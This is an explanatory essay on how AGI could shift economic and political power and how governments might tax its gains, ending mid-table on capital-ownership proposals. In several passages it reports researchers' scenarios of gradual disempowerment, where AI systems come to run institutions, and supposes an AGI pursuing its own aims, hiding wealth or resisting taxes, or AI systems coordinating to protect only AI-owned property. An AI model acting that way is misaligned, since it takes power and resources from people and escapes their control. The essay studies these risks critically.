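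If AI drafts a contract for $1 and a lawyer charges $100 to check it, making the AI free would lower the total cost by only about 1%. If a firm's agents draft 1,000 contracts a day and each lawyer can check 20, the firm needs 50 lawyers. If the agents then draft ten times as many, the firm must employ 500 lawyers or leave 90% of the contracts unchecked.

Skipping checks can be sensible. If 1% of contracts contain an error that costs $5,000, a $100 check prevents at most $50 of expected damage. If the error costs $50,000, the check could prevent $500 and is worth paying for. But if customers bear 90% of that loss, the firm saves at most $50 by checking and probably won't bother. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use unchecked AI for this reason, leaving other people with the hidden risk. Liability rules therefore affect how much firms check as well as who pays for errors.

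They also worry that fewer people will be able to check AI's work. Junior lawyers learn to spot errors by doing routine work, which AI would take over. Experts who correct AI systems also provide the data used to train their replacements.

AI can do some of the checking, but a checker built on the same model may miss the same errors, as Claudius's AI chief executive did. Checking with a different model would help, as would choosing tasks whose results a computer can verify exactly. A full AGI could, by definition, check a contract as well as a lawyer. Skilled checking would then no longer be scarce, but a customer would still need someone who could pay for mistakes.

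The guarantor of an AGI's work could be a person, an insurer or, if the law allowed it, an AI-run company with enough assets of its own. People with little money could not offer much of a guarantee, however good their judgement. If guaranteeing AGI's work became one of the last well-paid human jobs, most of the pay would go to people who already owned capital.

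## Would people keep their property and power if their labour were not needed?

Taxes, shareholdings and liability rules protect people only while a state enforces them. Most economic models of AGI assume that it will. Courts go on protecting property and voters can still remove a government, even though hardly anyone works. The argument against this assumption has three steps:

1. Rulers and elites gave ordinary people rights partly because they needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers.
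2. AGI would remove that need.
3. People's incomes and property would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

*The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 forum post, gives an early version of this argument. Its title comes from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. In the post's example, 10,000 people own all the AGI and robots, and can trade with each other and ignore everyone else. Strikes fail because nobody wants the strikers' labour, and revolts fail because robot soldiers never change sides. The owners might still pay everyone a basic income, but they could stop whenever they liked.

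### Did people get rights because states needed them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly for the first step of the argument. Competing states needed educated workers and motivated armies, so they had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need police and soldiers, who may refuse an order or join a coup.

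Carvalho puts more weight on fear. He argues that European elites gave up some of their wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and stopped their factories. He explains the welfare state as a way to prevent socialist revolution.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give a much older example in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. Bronze was so scarce that rulers could equip only a small elite of charioteers, who dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a mass infantry, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Armies of drones might reverse this, because whoever owned the factories would not need many soldiers.

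But being needed is not enough to give people rights. Feudal lords depended entirely on their peasants, and slave owners on their slaves. After the Black Death made workers scarce, serfdom faded in western Europe, while landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened it. Workers gained most where they could leave, strike or revolt. Carvalho also cites research that attributes the expansion of voting rights to rivalry within the elite.

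Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that industrialisation also made it easier for workers to organise, because they moved to cities and learned to read. AGI would make strikes useless, but people could still read, meet and vote. Labour was therefore an important source of ordinary people's power, but not the only one.

The need for people would also disappear in stages. A government might stop depending on office workers' taxes years before it could replace its soldiers and police, because replacing them takes capable robots as well as software. Until then, it would have to avoid antagonising the people who carried its weapons. But AI can weaken protest before then. Carvalho cites research on China which found that local governments buy facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduce unrest.

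### Would human elites or AI systems take over?

Carvalho thinks the main danger is other humans. A feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and a butcher, which tied him to his community. A family that owned a robot factory could have its robots grow food, make clothes and run the household, without dealing with anyone outside. The family would have no material interest in other people's health or education, so Carvalho expects such elites to oppose a universal basic income (UBI) and undo the social reforms of the twentieth century. He presents this as an unlikely catastrophe.

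Drago and Laine focus on the incentives of governments and companies. Governments build schools partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and companies offer good pay because they need staff. If AI provided the revenue instead, spending on people would earn no return. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the government would have no financial reason to fund schools. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse" and expect it to happen unless people act to prevent it.

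Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power without any human or AI seeking it. In their scenario, a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officials falls behind its rivals. Parliaments still vote, but AI systems draft the laws, explain them to politicians and apply them, until even the politicians have little control.

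They also argue that repairing one institution can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost their job. This solves an economic problem, but it also gives the state more power over these people, because they rely on it for food and rent while it no longer needs them for revenue.

| | Carvalho | Drago and Laine | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
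| Who gains power | A small human elite | Governments and AI companies, under human control at least for a while | AI systems and the institutions they run |
| Why others lose it | The elite no longer depends on them | Investing in them earns no return | Competition replaces them in every institution |
| How likely it is | Unlikely but catastrophic | The default outcome | A substantial risk |

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. It argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the income from capital still goes to humans. A few dozen people would control the leading states and AI companies. They could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate to prevent it. The critique guesses that, with obedient AI, all humans losing power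 is about a tenth as likely as a few people gaining extreme power over the rest.

It also describes how everyone might lose control if AI were slightly unreliable. Suppose cautious owners supervise their AI closely and earn 5% a year, while others let it decide everything and earn 10%. If each group starts with half of all capital, the cautious group's share falls to about 9% after 50 years. Most of the economy would then follow the AI's judgement, including its mistakes, although no AI had tried to seize control.

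The critique is persuasive about today's most powerful people, but it gives everyone else little reason to feel secure. The two dangers also call for different precautions, because making AI obedient protects people from AI systems but increases the power of whoever gives the orders. Perfectly obedient robot soldiers, for example, would remove the risk that AI takes over, but they would also replace human soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

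### What the economic models take for granted

Jan Kulveit also criticises economists directly. In a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dos Capital*, he mocks people who stop believing that their labour will always be valuable but then believe that their shares in AGI companies will be.

More broadly, he objects that economic models of AGI keep assumptions from economies run by humans. They usually assume that only humans consume, that people know what they want, and that somebody outside the model enforces property rights. AGI could make all three assumptions false. AI systems might own capital and spend the income on their own aims. They might influence adults' wishes as easily as parents influence a five-year-old's. And shares are entries in a database, which have value only while a state has enough force to uphold the owners' claims.

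Mowshowitz makes a similar reply to Trammell and Patel's argument that inequality would grow without limit. He agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises, but lists several they leave unstated:

- Humans remain the main owners of capital.
- They go on making sensible investments, although AI systems think far better than they do.
- Everyone respects private property indefinitely, even when one person owns a galaxy.
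- A human government can still collect the taxes that Trammell and Patel recommend.

Mowshowitz expects that voters would redistribute a great deal if they kept control. If they lost it, whoever took over would decide whether to redistribute, and any help for people without capital would be charity. He therefore puts the question of who holds power before the question of how to tax wealth.

This is a good reason to treat the models' predictions about wages and ownership as conditional on the law holding. They are still useful for the years when it probably will, but they are much less reliable for the next century.

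However, the criticism doesn't establish that the law would fail. Kulveit calculates that if a forecast relies on ten assumptions, each 60% likely to be right, all ten hold only 0.6% of the time. That figure is correct only if the assumptions are independent, but a state strong enough to enforce property law can probably collect taxes too, so the true probability could be much higher. Predictions of disempowerment also rely on chains of assumptions.

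### What resource-rich states show

Some governments already live largely on income that does not come from their citizens' work. The political scientist Ross traces the modern idea of the "rentier state" to Hossein Mahdavy, who in 1970 described states that receive large rents from abroad. Many such countries suffer from the "resource curse", with slower growth and worse government than countries without oil or minerals.

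Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. The example is weak because minerals still in the ground generate no income, and the country has suffered decades of war and misrule. Congo's government gets about a third of its revenue from mining, while Norway's gets about 30% from oil. The amounts per person are very different, but the comparison shows that a government's dependence on resources does not by itself determine how it treats people.

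Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocratic ruler throughout. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, think autocrats share their oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced a rebellion when he came to power in 1970. This explanation supports the pessimists, because a ruler with AI surveillance and robot soldiers would have much less to fear from rebels.

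Norway is more encouraging. It has saved its oil income in a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's strongest democracies. Long before it found oil, it had honest officials and a free press, and it had been a stable democracy since 1905. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Comparing countries before and after a discovery is more informative than comparing oil states with others, because bad government can itself leave a country with little to sell but oil.

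The analogy with AGI holds only in part. The first three features below come from Hazem Beblawi's 1987 definition, which Ross quotes, and Drago and Laine emphasise the other two.

| Feature | Oil state | Country with AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners pay the rents | Yes | Partly, because AI companies also sell at home |
| The rents go directly to the state | Yes | Only if the state owns or taxes the companies |
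| Few people help to produce them | Yes | Yes |
| The state needs people for other work | Yes | Less and less |
| The resource could run out | Yes | No |

Oil and AI differ in an important way in who receives the money. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), oil tends to create rentier states because it is the easiest industry to tax and because its high start-up costs encourage state ownership. AI also has high start-up costs, but in the United States private companies have paid most of them. The US government would depend on taxes from a few very large companies instead of owning the source of its income. Carvalho expects those companies to demand a say in how the government spends the money. Ordinary citizens could lose influence in both cases, but in the United States much of that influence would pass to companies.

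AGI would also remove protections that citizens have even in the worst oil states. Rulers there still need people to run ministries and the army, and falling reserves give them a reason to develop other industries. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can survive a large income that its citizens did not earn, but it still raises most of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs Norwegians as nurses, soldiers and civil servants. No country has yet tested whether democracy survives when the state does not need its citizens' work at all.

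### Why owners might respect one another's property

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that people could keep their property even if they could not defend it. His example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution, seize all of it and easily win the resulting war. He thinks they don't, mainly because people everywhere would then feel their own property was unsafe and stop investing.

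Something like this happened in Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and took grain from peasants. The economy collapsed, though the civil war also contributed, and Lenin soon allowed some private trade again.

Assadi would therefore let AI systems own property, so that they too would have something to lose if the law broke down. He says that Salib and Goldstein's (2026) case for AI rights assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour, whereas his own argument is meant to hold even if people do no useful work and live entirely on income from capital.

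The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people choosing a foreign country to retire to should care less about whether the locals share their values than about whether the locals obey laws that protect pensioners' savings. Humans living among far more capable robots would be in a similar position. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that people and robots should live among each other and use the same institutions to keep the peace, so that alliances include both. A robot that relied on the same courts as its human neighbours would have a reason to keep those courts working.

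Assadi accepts that his argument fails in some cases. A single AI far ahead of all others would have no other owners to reassure. He puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software at only 5% to 10%, but more recent signs that AI is speeding up AI research are a reason to raise that estimate. AI systems might also become so good at coordinating that they no longer needed property law, or they might agree to protect only property owned by AI. Mowshowitz expects something like this last outcome, because rulers have often seized the wealth of groups that were rich but politically weak.

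Taking one group's property need not threaten everyone else's if a clear line separates that group from the rest. One of Assadi's own historical examples shows how this can happen. In the 1830s the United States drove the Cherokees from land that it had recognised as theirs by treaty. Assadi points out that this made other tribes less willing to negotiate and prolonged costly wars. But white Americans went on buying and selling land without fearing that they would be next.

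The argument gives better protection against a human elite than against AI, because the line between humans and AI systems is very clear, while no obvious line separates large shareholders from small ones. A billionaire who helped to confiscate small shareholdings would have to worry that the limit would later be raised to include their own.

Secure property would also do little for people who have none, and owners can lose power while keeping their property. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's argument about England's landed aristocracy, which started from a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution.

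### Why transfers might continue

People without capital would need somebody to keep paying them. Trammell and Ho point out that essentially every developed country already supports large groups whose labour has little market value, especially the old and the disabled.

The comparison with today's pensioners and disabled people is weaker than it looks. Pensioners vote, and most paid taxes for decades. Workers who support them expect to grow old, and anyone can become disabled, but an owner of robots might be confident of never needing a basic income. Today's transfers also go from a working majority to people who cannot work, whereas after AGI a small minority might have to support nearly everyone.

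The cost of compensating workers would be less of an obstacle, because it would take up a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy. But Drago and Laine warn that wealth alone does not make governments generous, because greed and competition between states do not stop at any particular level of income.

Trammell and Ho suggest that transfers could continue with little need for kindness, because taxpayers enforce taxes on one another. If a rich person evades tax today, other taxpayers fund the courts that make that person pay, and they contribute because they would also be punished if they refused.

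On the island where 1,000 people own all the machines, for example, giving the other 9,000 back the $30,000 a year that each has lost would cost each owner $270,000 a year. Suppose any owner who refuses to pay the tax or help enforce it faces a $500,000 penalty.

| | Cost if the other owners enforce the tax | Cost if nobody enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| An owner who pays | $270,000 | $270,000 |
| An owner who refuses | $500,000 | 0 |

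An owner who expects the others to enforce the tax does better by paying, and one who expects no enforcement does better by refusing, so either widespread payment or widespread refusal can last indefinitely. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a shock, or a new bargain among the rich, could move society from one to the other. For instance, a government might suspend the payments during a war, after which nobody could make it resume them.

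Owners as a group would lose if they abandoned property law, because they all rely on it, but abandoning the transfers would save them $270 million a year between them, so they would always have a reason to renegotiate. The property of the rich would therefore be more secure than payments to the poor. The 9,000 can stop the owners from changing the rules as long as they can vote, so the payments are only as secure as elections are. This is why some proposals would give people their own capital instead of an income from the state.

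People may act before they know whether elections will survive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a slide towards disaster in which each change makes the next one worse and society puts up hardly any opposition. Jedlička argues that people act on what they expect, just as customers who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Serious conflict over AGI could therefore begin before AGI exists.

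Such conflict could be destructive, but it would come while ordinary people still had bargaining power. Workers can halt an economy by striking over who will own AGI, but only until AGI can replace them.

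## What could governments tax?

A state that can still enforce its laws could tax the gains from AGI, but the taxes it uses today would miss most of them. Rich countries rely mainly on taxing wages and, to a lesser extent, what people buy. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes two stages in which these taxes stop working. In the first, people earn little from work but still account for nearly all consumption. In the second, AGI systems also use up a growing share of what the economy produces, so a shrinking share goes to the consumer purchases that governments tax.

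### When people earn little but still do the spending

A tax on wages can't raise more than the total wage bill. If labour receives 5% of national income, even a 100% tax would raise no more than 5%. The practical limit is lower, because people work less when they keep less of their pay. According to Korinek and Lockwood, the most a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

where s is labour's share of income and ε is the percentage by which people cut their work when their take-home pay falls by 1%. The table assumes that ε is 0.5.

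| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

American governments collect about 25% of GDP in taxes. In this example, a wage tax could no longer raise that much once labour's share fell below about 29%, and voters would reject the necessary tax rates long before then. Revenue in dollars could still grow if the economy grew fast enough. But people tend to want better public services as a country gets richer, so the cost of government would probably grow too.

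For this stage Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption, such as through a value-added tax (VAT). They show that a consumption tax at a constant rate has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on the wealth people already own. Suppose a woman has $100,000 in savings and will earn another $400,000, measured in today's money. If the government adds 25% to all prices, her $500,000 buys $400,000 worth of goods, the same as if it had taken 20% of her wages and savings. When wages disappear, the part that falls on existing wealth remains, so the tax still reaches people who own the machines.

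A constant consumption tax also leaves the reward for saving unchanged, because a saver pays the same rate whenever she spends. A tax on investment returns can reduce what her savings will buy by more than the tax rate. At 5% a year, $100 grows to $432 in 30 years. If the government takes 20% of the return each year, it grows to only $324, so she can buy a quarter less. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government can always replace a tax on the normal return to capital with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off. The proof assumes, among other things, that everyone can borrow freely and that differences in earning power never change.

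If the government pays the revenue from a consumption tax back in equal amounts, a high enough rate makes people's consumption nearly equal. Suppose nobody earns wages, and one person has $190 to spend while another has $10. A 100% tax would let them consume $145 and $55 worth of goods. At 900%, the figures would be $109 and $91.

No government could enforce a 900% consumption tax, because people would smuggle, barter and make things at home. Even a moderate tax encourages some untaxed work, since it makes a dishwasher more expensive but not washing up by hand. Korinek and Lockwood suggest higher rates on goods that people use in untaxed activities, an approach economists today mostly consider too complicated to be worthwhile. They would also accept some tax on the normal return to capital if the consumption tax could not be raised high enough. Replacing all present American taxes with a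 consumption tax would take a rate of about 37.5%, which is high but conceivable, and many countries already have systems for collecting VAT.

A bigger weakness is that a consumption tax doesn't reach money until somebody spends it. Trammell and Patel object that ownership would keep concentrating in the meantime. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) also want policies that reach capital directly. In their model, production needs both thinking and physical equipment. Once AI can do all the thinking, compute and robots become the scarce input, and their share of income rises towards 100%. They conclude that inequality will fall lastingly only if people share ownership of that equipment or the income from it.

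The two papers' positions differ less than it seems, because a consumption tax also reaches income from robots when the owners spend it. The difference matters for income the owners never spend, which a consumption tax doesn't reach but which still gives them power.

### When machines absorb the output

Consumption is about two thirds of American income. If it fell to 10% of output because the rest went into chips, power stations and robots for AGI's own use, a 37.5% consumption tax would raise less than 4% of output. Raising 25% of output would require a rate of 250%.

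Korinek and Lockwood suggest two ways this could happen. A few people might own the AI industry, have all they want and reinvest the rest, or AGI systems might gather resources for their own purposes. In either case, a government would have to tax capital itself, including the normal return, which it should mostly leave untaxed in the first stage.

They treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much wood to cut from a growing tree. In their model, an AGI owns all the capital, spends some of its output on its own aims and reinvests the rest. Each year the government takes a fraction τ of what the AGI would otherwise reinvest, and people live on it. A higher τ gives people more now but makes all later payments grow more slowly. People's total welfare is

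ln τ ÷ (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − β)² + a constant

where β is how much people value a gain next year compared with the same gain this year. The first term rises with the tax because people receive a larger fraction each year. The second falls because the capital grows more slowly. The sum is highest when τ = 1 − β, so the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4% a year.

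The tax takes roughly 4% of the capital each year, which is about 40% of the return if capital earns 10%. The table starts with capital of 100 and leaves out what the AGI spends on itself.

| Yearly tax on capital | Growth of capital | First payment | After 16 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 1 | 4 | 13 | 74 |
| 4% | 6% | 4 | 10.2 | 23 | 74 |
| 8% | 2% | 8 | 11 | 14 | 22 |
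| 10% (the whole return) | 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the government takes the whole return, people receive 10 a year for ever. A 4% tax pays them only 4 in the first year, but the annual payment passes 10 after about 16 years, and the total paid catches up after about 29 years. Someone who is 70 when the tax begins would therefore do better if the government took the whole return. A 1% tax takes about 50 years to overtake the 4% tax, which is longer than most people would want to wait.

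The exact match with the discount rate depends on the assumption that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare. If people cared more about evening out consumption over time, they would want to enjoy some of the later wealth sooner. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the best tax rate could then be about 11% if capital earned 20% a year. With a 10% return, the same formula gives about 7%.

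They also assume that shortages of land or energy never limit the growth of capital, and that the AGI doesn't hide its wealth, resist the tax or reinvest less because of it. An AGI with its own aims might well do all three. If scarce land or energy slowed growth, people would gain less by waiting and should take more now.

The best rate also depends on whether future governments can collect the tax. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that people permanently lose the power to do so. A payment next year is then worth 0.96 × 0.98, or about 94%, of one today, and the best rate rises to about 6%. With a 10% chance each year, it is nearly 14%. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, keeping the tax low now to collect more later could leave most of the gains with machines that people no longer control.

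Governments could model such a tax on corporation tax, which they already collect from legal persons that aren't human. But companies can usually deduct the falling value of their equipment and the interest on their debts, which exempts much of the normal return, so a harvesting tax would have to remove that exemption.

### Tokens, compute and robots

Most proposals for taxing AI are aimed at something visible, such as chips or robots. Korinek and Lockwood sort these proposals by whether the tax would fall on consumption, equipment or rents.

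| What the government taxes | What the tax falls on | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, the small pieces of data that AI models process | AI services | Useful if only consumers pay | Misses what AGI keeps for itself |
| Robot services, such as home cleaning | Consumption | Useful | Misses what AGI keeps for itself |
| Compute | Equipment | Discourages investment | May be needed |
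| Robots | Equipment | Discourages investment | May be needed |
| Rents | Profit above the normal return | Useful | Useful |
| Land, minerals and radio spectrum | Things nobody can make more of | Useful | Useful |

A compute tax does harm in the first stage because businesses use compute to make other things. Suppose a hospital can analyse a scan with $8 of compute or $9 of a specialist's time. A 25% tax raises the cost of compute to $10, so the hospital uses the specialist. Each scan now uses $1 more in resources, and the government collects nothing. If the government taxed the finished service instead, the hospital would still choose the cheaper method. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees set out the general principle in 1971 that governments should tax what people consume and leave firms' choice of inputs alone.

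Albrecht makes the same case in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). Drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection all use compute, so a tax would make them more expensive. He also asks what would count as compute, since phones and games consoles compute too. Firms could avoid a narrowly defined tax by relabelling what they do, while a broad definition would cover everything with a processor.

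The hospital example assumes that the specialist could earn about $9 elsewhere. If the alternative is unemployment, keeping the specialist wastes much less, and a tax that slows automation is easier to defend. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. Korinek and Lockwood accept that a tax on robots could push inventors towards machines that help workers instead of replacing them, but they add that this stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

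The type of tax matters if the aim is to slow automation. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, ten firms automate too much because each ignores the sales its rivals lose when it lays off workers. With AI at $80 per task, a firm that automates alone gains $16.50. A 50% tax on profits leaves it with $8.25, so it still automates. A tax of $31.50 per automated task, equal to the sales the other nine firms lose, would stop it. If AI cost only $30, the firm would gain $66.50 before the tax and would automate anyway. The tax would therefore block only automation that leaves the firms worse off as a group.

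In the second stage, human consumers buy little of what the AGI makes, so a tax on finished goods would no longer raise enough money. Compute is now the AGI's main productive asset, so taxing it becomes a practical way to harvest the AGI's capital. A compute tax would still slow growth, but the harvesting calculation already includes that effect.

Token taxes have become popular partly because AI companies already count tokens to bill customers. *Position* (2026), which supports them, proposes a tax set as a percentage of the bill. The company whose computers run the model would check the count, and the government could use an average if the check failed. The money would go to the country where people use the AI, which would help countries without data centres.

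A fixed charge per token would work badly. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites an estimate that the price of a token has fallen about two-hundredfold a year. A charge of $1 per million tokens would add 10% to a price of $10, but a year later it would add 2,000% to a price of 5 cents. AI companies could also redefine what a token is.

A percentage tax avoids the first problem but still raises the cost of everything businesses make with AI, unless they are exempt. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt them. Albrecht points out that the result is just a sales tax on AI services, and that with a general consumption tax the government would not need to establish whether a human or a machine had done the work.

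Robots are no easier to define. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked, "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that scholars raised similar doubts about earlier proposals for robot taxes. It also considers separate taxes aimed at particular harms from AI.

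### The American bills

On 6 August 2026, three Democratic members of the House of Representatives introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill would tax either the value of tokens or revenue from AI services, whichever raised more, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rates would be 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue while unemployment was 5% or less, and would rise with unemployment. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as childcare and housebuilding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models.

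Linking the tax rate to unemployment would raise more money when more people needed help, without another vote in Congress. But the starting rates would raise little. Even if AI companies' sales reached 10% of GDP, a 3% tax on them would raise only 0.3% of GDP, while compensating office workers in Anthropic's extreme scenario would take about 9% of GDP.

Other bills would tax data centres. Representative Andrea Salinas wants to charge large ones 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. Senator Ron Wyden proposes taxing their operators' receipts and ending several tax breaks, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. One of these breaks lets operators deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it.

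Removing a tax break that favours machines over workers is easier to justify than a new tax on compute. Albrecht, who opposes a compute tax, cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's point that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one earning the same revenue with 1,000 machines. However, the Tax Foundation, a think tank, argues that data centres should deduct investment under the same rules as other businesses, and that governments should tax the resulting profits instead.

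Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that taxes on AI are meant both to slow its use and to raise money, but a tax that greatly reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax. They would instead tax income from capital more effectively across the whole economy. Any of these measures would need political support, and Thomson Reuters' *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* suggests that Republicans are reluctant.

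### Rents and land

Taxing only rents avoids much of this conflict because it shouldn't discourage investors. On the island where wages fall and 1,000 people own everything, rents come to $600 million a year. A 45% tax on them would raise $270 million, enough to repay each of the other 9,000 people the $30,000 they lost.

A large profit can be a reward for risk. Suppose ten start-ups each invest $1 billion in AI. Nine lose everything and one gets back $12 billion. Investors as a group have earned 20% on their $10 billion, although the winner's $11 billion profit, viewed alone, looks like an enormous rent. If the government took half of that profit, investors would get back only $6.5 billion in total, and they would not have invested if they had expected this tax.

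A government could avoid this by sharing losses as well. With a 50% tax on cash flow, it would refund $5 billion of the original investment and later take $6 billion of the winner's receipts. Investors would put in $5 billion and get back $6 billion, still a return of 20%. Korinek and Lockwood consider such a tax sound in theory but hard to implement, because it has to treat gains and losses alike. Voters might also object to refunds for failed AI companies.

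Land is the classic source of rent, because taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and some unique datasets. But a heavy tax on minerals would discourage people from searching for more, so their supply may be less fixed than it looks. Owners of natural resources also receive only about 5% of the world's income, so taxing land and minerals could not replace wage taxes unless AGI made them much more valuable.

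The most valuable rent may belong to the AI companies. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds that the lasting surplus comes from owning a model and its brand. It suggests that a country importing AI could tax the licence fees sent abroad. This would give a government like Bangladesh's some income from foreign AI companies even though it can't tax their shareholders. A company with no close rival might pass the tax on to its customers, so the country would also need some bargaining power.

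### What faster growth would do to public debt

Governments may hope that AI will make the economy grow so fast that they need no new taxes. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) test whether this could happen in the United States. They start from an official projection in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056, and add four AI scenarios. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios and assume no change in policy.

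| | Everyone gains | Only the top fifth gain | Job losses, with new jobs | Large permanent job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra productivity growth a year | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Extra GDP after 30 years | 16% | 16% | 16% | 35% |
| Unemployment rate | Unchanged | Unchanged | +1 point | +2 points |
| Labour force participation rate | Unchanged | Unchanged | −1 point | −4 points |
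| Who receives the extra income | Everyone, in proportion | Workers and owners in the top fifth | Workers and owners in the top fifth | Owners of capital in the top fifth |
| Change in debt after 30 years, in points of GDP | −39 | −49 | −49 | −49 |
| Debt after 30 years, as a share of GDP | 136% | 126% | 126% | 126% |

Debt is lower than projected in every case, but still higher than today. In the mildest case, 30 of the 39 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 come from higher tax revenue. For example, pensions for people who have already retired rise with prices instead of wages, and the projection limits spending on schools, roads and defence for a decade. Dynan and colleagues warn that part of the improvement may not be real, because Congress has usually kept such spending roughly in line with GDP over long periods.

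Debt falls further when only the top fifth of households gain, because they pay an average of 25.9% of their income in tax, compared with 20.6% for all households.

The case with large permanent job loss has twice the extra productivity growth, yet debt falls by the same 49 points. The extra income goes entirely to capital, which Dynan and colleagues assume the government taxes at only about 15%. They assume that half of this income is the normal return on new investment, taxed at about 10%, and half comes from existing assets and higher profits, taxed at about 28%. The average is 19%, which they reduce to 15% to allow for evasion. If the government taxed all the extra income at 25.9%, debt would fall by 94 points, to about 81% of GDP.

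Debt is a poor measure of how well a country is coping with AI. It ends up 10 points lower in the case with large job loss than in the mildest case, even though about 10 million people have lost their work. The figures don't include any new programme to help them.

The calculation supports Gordon and Patel's view that the tax rate on capital matters more than any special tax on AI. Their options include raising tax rates on company profits and capital gains, and ending the rule that cancels tax on gains when the owner dies. A higher rate would do the least harm when applied to the half of the income that doesn't come from new investment. Albrecht's warning that workers end up paying part of a capital tax would still apply to the other half, because most people would still be working.

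Even the most severe of the four cases is mild compared with AGI. GDP takes 30 years to rise by 35% in that case, while in Anthropic's extreme scenario it is 32% higher by 2030.

Automation could leave European governments worse off, because they tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for most health care and education out of taxes. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the 27 countries of the European Union. If a country taxes wages at 40% and income from capital at 20%, it loses revenue equal to 1% of national income for every 5 percentage points of that income that shift from labour to capital. In the paper's main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger and public services grow as fast as people want, but at current tax rates the deficit rises by nearly 1% of GDP.

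If governments keep services at their present level instead, the deficit falls by 1.5% of output. Services could grow by 7.3% without increasing the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. As in the United States, growth helps the budget only if public spending grows more slowly than the rest of the economy.

Governments could more than offset the extra deficit by raising benefits only in line with prices or wages, but people who depend on benefits would fall further behind everyone else. The deficit also rises if foreigners supply all the extra capital, even when services don't grow, because much of the profit leaves the country before its government can tax it.

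## Who should own the capital, and how should people be paid from it?

A government that can tax AGI can pay the money out as cash every year, or use it to acquire assets and let the public live on the income from them. Trammell and Ho argue that the proposals differ mainly in how much control they give people over the capital itself. The table lists five proposals, from least control to most.

| Proposal | What people receive | Who votes the shares | What could end it |
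|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever donors choose to give | Private owners | Donors stop giving |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Regular cash from the state | Private owners | Parliament cuts the payment |
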